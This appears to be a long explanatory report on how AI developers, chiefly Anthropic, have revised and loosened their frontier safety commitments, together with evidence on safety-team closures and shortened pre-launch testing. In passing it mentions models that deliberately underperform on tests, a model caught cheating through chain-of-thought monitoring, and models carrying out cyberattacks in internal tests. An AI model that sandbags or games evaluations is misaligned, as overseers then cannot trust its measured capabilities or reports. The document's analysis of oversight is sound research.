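All three reasons depend on a claim about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The policy says this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, which any developer could claim about itself.

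Karnofsky instead says the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and he does not regard the lack of regulation as recent news. He believes both his account and the company's are honest, and thinks they differ because people remember the policy's purpose differently. A government more open to regulation would be grounds for restoring the pause commitment if politics was the main reason for dropping it, but not if the commitment was badly designed.

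### The escape clause

Williams and Freund found an escape clause from the old pledge in both earlier generations of the policy. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version's clause was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

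METR had recommended such flexibility in 2023, provided that a company using it told its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic could therefore have kept the pledge and invoked the clause when it needed to.

Karnofsky considered this but rejected it. He expected the announcement to cause little alarm, because the evidence of danger would be ambiguous, and other companies might conclude they could scrap their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Staff would also have had two incompatible plans, the Roadmap and the old list of safeguards, without knowing which to follow. Williams and Freund add that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

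The clause makes the rewrite a smaller change than it first appears, but the rewrite did reverse the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if it had grounds to think that a rival lacked them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are equally careful. Outsiders and competitors rarely know what is happening inside an AI company, and when they don't, the looser rule now applies instead of the stricter one.

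### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Habryka objects more to how Anthropic's employees described the policy than to its wording. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He had warned for years that Anthropic could not secure its models against states, and would therefore have to change the requirement before meeting it. By his account, employees dismissed this warning and told him to defer to the company's security chief.

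Habryka also argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes. He imagines a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The assurance was accurate at the time, but the user would be right to feel deceived.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka cited, rejects this reading. He says he was answering a claim that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He says it did, and that whether the company might later change the policy was a separate question. He also says he had always made clear that such policies would work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

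Karnofsky concedes more, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to a unilateral pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he points to the escape clause and to Anthropic's stated right to revise the policy. Commenters checked his consistency with his own Carnegie primer. One quoted its statement that companies would delay models if needed to get safeguards in place. Another quoted a later passage suggesting that companies reserve the right to stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from his complaint about mixed messages.

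Karnofsky also denies that Anthropic can revise the policy at will, noting that the rewrite took a year of effort. That is evidence that the policy was hard to change, but the people who had to be persuaded were the company's own leaders and staff, and outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no say.

Anthropic has the better case on the policy's text, which did allow for revision, but the critics are more persuasive about what a reasonable listener would have believed, and Karnofsky's concession supports them. The harm this did is harder to establish. Habryka says that some people in AI safety made plans assuming that leading companies would protect their models from foreign governments. But another commenter, who had discussed that level of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

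The two sides also disagree about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects that in the present climate it would make Anthropic look deluded, and that rivals would use the opening to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more convincing when it comes from a company that is winning the race. He can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause on its own, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

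Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors may use it as an excuse. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since it promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one.

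### Whether embarrassment is enough

The Roadmap keeps the public goals but removes the threat to halt new models. Whether the goals are enough without the threat depends on which of them motivated people at ASL-3. Karnofsky thinks it was mostly the goals. Everyone knew that leadership supported them, so anyone whose decision put a goal at risk met objections. He expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and bad performance reviews to remain a strong incentive, though a weaker one than the possibility of a halt.

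Anthropic's announcement gives more weight to the threat to launches. It says the old policy was meant to make the company treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. A product manager who wants to ship a model has a strong reason to help finish a filter if the launch depends on it, and much less reason if the only penalty is a poor public grade. ASL-3 involved both a public goal and a threat to the launch, so it can't show how well either works alone. The Roadmap is a better test, and it now has about eight months of results.

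### The Roadmap's record

The table draws on Anthropic's current Roadmap (2026), last updated on 19 October, and its archive, *Previous goals* (2026). All the verdicts are Anthropic's own.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
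| Inventory and cost estimate for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
| Oversight of Claude's training and behavior | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
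| Automated red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, expanded in October |

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. The test paired eight bounty questions with three generations of filters, and the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The company reached this ambitious target early, much as Karnofsky hoped. But the comparison left out chemical weapons, which the goal had also covered.

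In May, Anthropic used the new flexibility to postpone work on an extremely secure research environment by four and a half months and put people on broad security improvements instead. Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out these "unsexy" tasks. At the time, the company doubted that networks cut off from the internet were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had done little of the physical security work that the goal also called for, because it chose to spend the effort elsewhere.

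Anthropic did worst on its alignment goal. It had promised to check its training data and Claude's behavior against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants the model to act. It kept the constitution up to date and made studies of the model's internal workings part of its assessments. It also checked a sample of training data, but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a defensible reason. Anthropic also promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models, and admits that it did less of this than it had intended.

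Anthropic then retired the goal while it considers which goals would help alignment most. The Roadmap now has no dated goal under alignment, although the planned monitoring of internal development should help catch misbehaving models. The policy requires Anthropic to try not to weaken goals just because it could not meet them. Anthropic fell short on one part of the retired goal and found another part useless, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it followed this rule.

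Of the five former goals in the archive, Anthropic counts four as completed and one as retired, a respectable record for goals that nobody could enforce. But some were easy. Starting a project and writing an internal report take little pressure, and Anthropic had said in advance that it was highly confident of doing both. After finishing the data retention report, the company decided against a follow-up goal because other internal processes would keep the work moving.

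Anthropic has since added two policy goals. The first is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026. The second is a framework on the pace of AI development, due a month later. Anthropic could also meet the second goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

### The policy since February

Anthropic issued four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, the latest, took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report, but it also narrows internal access to the full text, which must now go to at least 200 employees rather than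 to all staff with regular clearance, as the policy previously promised.

The most consequential edits concern the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, models improve 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two, so they would have to improve about 81-fold in a single year to meet this second condition.

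Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means AI could be responsible for much of the field's progress without triggering the threshold.

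Anthropic still has some reason not to declare the threshold crossed, though far less than when a declaration could have forced it to stop. The two surviving promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold, and a Risk Report on such a model needs an outside review if it is heavily redacted. A thin Techkoll report from November 2026 said that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. It also mentioned criticism of the company for racing toward AI that can build itself, which hints that this threshold was involved but doesn't establish it.

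Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once bad news no longer forced a pause. The August report gives this some support. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The report also covered two unreleased models more capable than any Anthropic had released, and disclosed the missing filters in the contractor conversations. Although these disclosures suggest candor, METR's October review found the report's evidence on misalignment far from adequate.

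On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this one. The November decision is consistent with his view because it holds back the release of new models, not their development. It shows that a company can stop doing something profitable without having promised to, but outsiders then have no written condition for judging when it may start again.

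## How often companies loosen their own commitments

Other companies besides Anthropic have loosened their commitments. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frontier safety frameworks and found that about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Most of the obvious objections don't undermine this figure, but it excludes the many commitments that companies added.

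### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions made by the seven developers with more than one labeled version. Six of the seven revisions Zhu left out were Anthropic's, mostly because the company had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

Zhu counted any statement of what a company will do as a commitment, whether its wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that covered the same thing, then classed the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as added.

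Only material changes counted. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu ranked strength on a ladder with four rungs:

1. "must", "will" and plain statements of what the company does
2. "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"
3. "may", "could" and "consider"
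4. "recommend" and "encourage"

Rewording a promise did not count if the promise stayed on the same rung of the ladder. Under a separate rule for lists, dropping one of four listed kinds of test was material if the company had introduced the list with "including", but not if it had used "for example".

### Testing the 75%

Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and the other 76 strengthened one. The table uses Zhu's data to show how the 75% share changes under other ways of counting.

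| What is counted | Loosened | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material changes to existing commitments | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| The same, without relocations | 222 | 298 | Just under 75% |
| The same, without changes that went both ways | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| The same, without Anthropic | 127 | 189 | 67% |
| Material changes including added commitments | 230 | 479 | 48% |
| All commitments in the older versions | 230 | 536 | 43% |

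Relocating a commitment may not count as loosening it, since a company might move it somewhere more binding. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into its compliance document, which California law requires it to follow, but the new wording is vaguer. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected tests by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned", while the compliance document describes security controls only as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". There were only eight relocations, too few to matter either way.

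Mixed changes affect the result more. Zhu coded a commitment as weakened when a company made it stricter in one respect and looser in another. If all of these changes were improvements on balance, the share coded as weakened would fall to about 58%.

The result depends most on how additions are counted. Companies added 173 commitments, and if each counts as a tightening, companies tightened commitments slightly more often than they loosened them (249 times against 230). But a third of the additions came from Meta's April 2026 revision, and without Meta, the loosened share is 55% even when additions count as tightenings. Zhu also had only an English summary of Naver's first framework, so some of Naver's 9 additions may not be new.

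Adding a new commitment also may not make up for losing an old one. Zhu's count gives every commitment the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as holding an internal discussion less often. The last row of the table matters most to someone who relied on a particular promise. When a company revised its framework, an existing commitment had on average a 43% chance of becoming looser, a 14% chance of becoming stricter and a 43% chance of staying materially the same. The chance of loosening ranged from 2% in two small revisions by xAI to 81% in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

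No second human coded the data. An AI system built on Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries one by one and sampled the rest. In a later check, two other Claude models coded 50 entries without seeing Zhu's answers. They classified 78% and 77% as loosened, compared with Zhu's 85%. A different coder would therefore probably lower the headline figure a little but not reverse the finding. However, the models followed Zhu's rules and were made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. If this biased the results in Anthropic's favor, the effect must have been small, because Anthropic's two traced revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosened commitments.

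The study also measures only text, so it can't show whether the work behind a commitment changed.

### How specific the promises were

Loosening can be measured only if the company's original commitment was definite. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in late 2025 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a framework combining the best practices found across the twelve companies would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices that others already use.

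Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would accept, which is perhaps the most relevant area here, and none reached 25%. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it. A company with no explicit limit can accept more risk without changing its written commitments.

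Zhu's count penalizes companies that made specific commitments and kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic, which had the highest score, loosened the most commitments, while Cohere, which had the lowest, loosened none because it never revised its framework.

### What companies changed and why

Anthropic made the first major revision to its commitments in October 2024, after finishing one round of its three-monthly model tests three days late. It disclosed the delay itself and said that the extra days had led to better tests. The revision lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

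The company reported three other lapses at the same time. It had replaced one of its tests without updating the policy and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One set of tests was also not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. The company began tracking missing techniques, and it changed the policy in response to the other lapses, including the late tests.

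Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and few companies would have admitted to missing a date by three days. Still, a team feels little pressure from a deadline if it can expect the company to extend it after a miss. The same revision added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research and required written reports on models' capabilities and safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity.

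Two months later, as it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The policy that took effect on 14 May defines them as anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard still covered employees without such access, and it had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

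Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk at this level comes from many people using a model without effective safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief could also give many people access by publishing a stolen copy. The timing suggests that the company was also adjusting the standard to what it could meet, which fits Karnofsky's account.

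OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew more public criticism. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To make an adjustment, the company must rigorously confirm the release, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

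*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the clause as a sign that competition governs OpenAI's decisions and warned of a race to the bottom. The clause's last condition is meant to prevent such a race, and Anthropic's escape clause at the time had no similar condition. But a company whose safeguards are always only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer could still end up with weak ones, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

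OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework. It said persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm and that it would rely on rules for users and monitoring for misuse. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a particular use. According to a footnote in the framework, models adapted from a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

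Some changes were improvements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Safeguards Reports, which set out how the company will protect a dangerous model and check that the protection works. It also committed OpenAI to study several newer risks, including models that deliberately underperform on tests.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI research and made another edit to the same sentence that may matter more. The threshold had covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, but now covers only one that "has been used" that way. On a literal reading, Google DeepMind can now wait until the acceleration has happened before treating the threshold as met. The same revision changed a promise that red-teaming "will" update the company's safety arguments into a statement that it "may" update them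 if the company thinks this necessary.

The company's explanation was general. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the new definitions identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also announces a threshold for harmful manipulation and says that safety reviews will now cover large-scale internal use of advanced research models.

Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and loosened six. The company promised to review the framework at least once a year and added lower thresholds that should catch less extreme risks sooner. In September, it had said it would accept the risk from a dangerous model "if, for example," certain conditions were met. The April revision dropped "for example", which made those conditions requirements. They still leave plenty of room for judgment, and the research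 threshold still has no number.

xAI explained none of its four revisions. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards. The new framework also includes a sentence about information that the company "may also provide", which is only on the third rung of Zhu's ladder. Over the whole revision xAI loosened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7, so the changes went both ways.

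### What companies told their readers

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision (a changelog, redline or announcement) would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. Posts that employees wrote in a personal capacity, such as Karnofsky's, did not count. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Zhu's code | What changed | What the company wrote |
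|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta (April 2026) had said it would not release a model that tests placed at its high-risk threshold. It will now do so if safeguards bring the risk down enough. | "Do not release" changed to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Microsoft (February 2026) had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve. | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
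| Silent | OpenAI (April 2025) had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access for red-teaming. It kept only a discretionary provision for outside testing. | Nothing |

Microsoft's change is a small example of a law weakening a voluntary promise. The EU Code of Practice requires companies to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and Microsoft relaxed its own schedule to match.

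The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account doesn't identify. On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent, and on the lenient reading it does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies did not announce 118 of them (30%, the lenient rate) and only partly announced another 134. Together, these 252 changes make up 64% of the total (the strict rate). Both rates include added commitments as well as changes to old ones.

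The rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company loosens three related promises and describes only the general area, counting each one separately gives three unidentified changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The rates also leave out xAI, which published no accounts of its changes. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The published averages therefore make the industry look more open than it is, because they exclude a company that explained nothing.

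A company can explain a revision at length and still leave out many of the changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite was more than 14,000 words long but, on the strict reading, did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. Microsoft listed six items to cover 21 changes and fully identified only three. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

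A redline solves most of the problem, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. As a check, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlines, for the April 2026 revision. Anthropic described two clarifications that it said did not significantly change the policy, and smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, while the written summaries left two unidentified on the strict reading.

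Companies sometimes replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of these edits were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from covering models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available to covering only those that exceeded them.

One of Zhu's leading examples of a silent change is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic loosened its pause commitment without abandoning it. Anthropic originally promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced that promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its changelog did not mention the change. But under the policy as of May 2025, Anthropic would still pause training a sufficiently capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

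### Decoupling or structural secrecy

On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of the commitments they loosened (130 of 187) and 52% of those they strengthened (28 of 54). Zhu uses this gap to choose between two explanations for why companies' accounts of their changes are incomplete.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a large organization, each specialist sees their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small departures from the rules add up. If the same is true of safety frameworks, the people who write a changelog would describe the changes they intended and miss the rest. Their accounts would have gaps, but there would be no particular reason for the gaps to favor the company.

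Decoupling does predict gaps that favor the company. An organization that keeps up a formal structure to win outsiders' approval has reason to publicize what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu therefore considers decoupling a better explanation for the difference between 70% and 52%, but accepts that structural secrecy fits the many vague, partly announced changes. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything; the people who write a changelog may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

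The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears from the two percentages. On the lenient reading, companies said nothing about 33% of loosened commitments (61 of 187) and 30% of strengthened ones (16 of 54), so the gap nearly disappears. The original gap comes from how often companies mentioned an area without saying that they had loosened it.

Whether a company announced a change is the hardest distinction to code. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two Claude models that coded the sample reached an alpha of 0.92 with Zhu on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

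Much of the gap also comes from one company. Google DeepMind loosened 23 commitments in its two traced revisions and, by Zhu's coding, fully announced none of them, while it fully announced 11 of the 17 it strengthened. Without Google DeepMind, the rates are 65% and 59%. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which supports Zhu's finding, but in one of those seven it is only two percentage points. Some revisions also strengthened very few commitments; OpenAI's strengthened two.

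The term "decoupling" also does not quite fit, because Zhu compares a policy with the company's description of it. Even a clear result would not show whether the company followed the policy.

### Before and after January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% (92 of 153 changes) in the three revisions with an account before that date to 67% (160 of 239) in the five after it. It should have fallen if the requirement had made companies more open. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changes to existing commitments that loosened them fell from 78% before that date to 72% after it.

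Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, and the mix of companies is another reason for caution. OpenAI's revision came before the date, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Naver came after it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revisions with accounts both before and after it. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their revisions also differed greatly in size, since Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and Google DeepMind made a modest update. SB 53 could have made both companies more open than they would otherwise have been, or had no effect on either.

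## Safety teams, budgets and release dates

The work behind a safety policy depends on people, computing power and time. Companies publish very little about these resources, so most of the evidence comes from former employees, journalists and occasional company statements.

Legal deadlines and internal commitments push a company to do safety work, but a product release date usually pushes it to finish that work early. Final tests need a nearly finished model, so they come last, and delays in earlier work reduce the time left for them. If a company plans four weeks of testing but training finishes three weeks late, it has to delay the launch or cut testing to one week. A law or policy that requires the tests but sets no minimum time for them leaves that choice to the company.

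### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company set a four-year deadline and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that OpenAI had never explained whether its promise meant a steady share of computing power each year or most of it in the fourth year. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

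OpenAI's 20% promise applied to the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of total capacity could have shrunk even if the company kept the promise in full. Suppose the team could use a fifth of that capacity for all four years, and the company's total capacity doubled every year. The team's share would be 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth.

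Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research.

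OpenAI told US senators that summer that the 20% of computing power it had promised had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. Work to prevent misuse of today's chatbot, for example, could count toward the new version of the promise but not the original. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept either version.

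In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the monitoring would take about a tenth as much compute as all of its inference.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring grows as the company runs more models, so it is more secure than a pledge fixed in 2023. Researchers also don't have to ask for it every quarter, because OpenAI now requires monitoring for certain kinds of work. But monitoring catches bad behavior in current models, while the Superalignment team was supposed to find methods for future ones. Funding for that research isn't tied to how many models the company runs.

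### What happened after teams closed

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Brundage wrote that neither was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. The team's economists joined another group, and its other members moved to different parts of the company.

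In February 2026 Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization. Despite its name, the team had mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so its closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's testing or safeguards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given one of the few estimates of headcount. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate depends on who counts as working on long-term safety. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not give a number.

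Some of the Superalignment team's work continued. Two of its researchers, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, co-authored an OpenAI study in March 2025 on catching a model cheating by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. By August 2026, OpenAI was using this kind of monitoring across much of its research. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research. A count of closed teams would leave out all of this work, but no one can know what the original team would have achieved with the computing power it expected.

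Microsoft had an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. An executive had told the team that company leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

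Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had increased its overall investment in responsible AI. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that product staff often did not know how to apply those rules, and that the team's job had been to show them. If they are right, decoupling could start simply because the closure left the policy in place but removed the people who turned it into design decisions.

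In January 2024, Paresh Dave reported in Wired that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team after the team's leader left. The team had about 30 people and had reviewed more than 500 projects the previous year. Most of the reviewers moved to the trust and safety department, so the reviews could continue, but outsiders cannot check whether the new department was as willing to object.

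Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into product and infrastructure groups in late 2023. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for changes to Meta's products. Previously, staff reviewers had to approve a change before launch. Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for new and complicated ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October 2025, Meta laid off staff in its risk organization.

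A company that automates reviews can report that it still assesses every change, and perhaps more changes than before. Meta has not published the figure that matters, which is how often a review stops or alters a launch.

### Where safety staff get their authority

Two interview studies help explain why these teams are so easy to break up. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. It describes gaps between policies, practices and outcomes.

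Launch schedules were one of three main obstacles to ethics work. The companies organized work around releasing products, so raising an ethical problem meant asking colleagues to risk a launch date that their own success depended on. The second obstacle was that product teams pursued numerical goals, and many harms are hard to quantify. The third was frequent reorganization. Ethics staff relied on knowing how a product worked and on being trusted by the people building it, and they had to build up that knowledge and trust again after reorganizations.

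Their authority was therefore largely personal. They had to persuade colleagues who were free to ignore them and risked their standing when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. A company can avoid much of this by giving someone a formal role in decisions, as Anthropic did with the officer who coordinated ASL-3.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. Many described companies that took up responsible-AI work only in reaction to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and held nobody accountable for it. Outside pressure can therefore give a team authority for a while, but the team needs another source of authority once that pressure fades.

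Neither study can show how common these problems are, because people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated or committed. Most interviewees worked on problems such as bias and fairness, not catastrophic risks. Safety researchers at a company like OpenAI may have more influence because they also help build the models.

The closures suggest that individual leaders matter. The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both ended when their leaders left, and Google's reorganization also followed a departure. But the departures did not necessarily cause the closures. By Leike's account, the Superalignment team had been losing arguments over resources for months, so his resignation was partly a result of the team's weak position.

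### Shorter tests before a launch

The best-known case of a release date putting pressure on safety testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that July that employees had felt pressed to finish the tests under the company's new Preparedness Framework in time for the launch. The tests took one week. One person said OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

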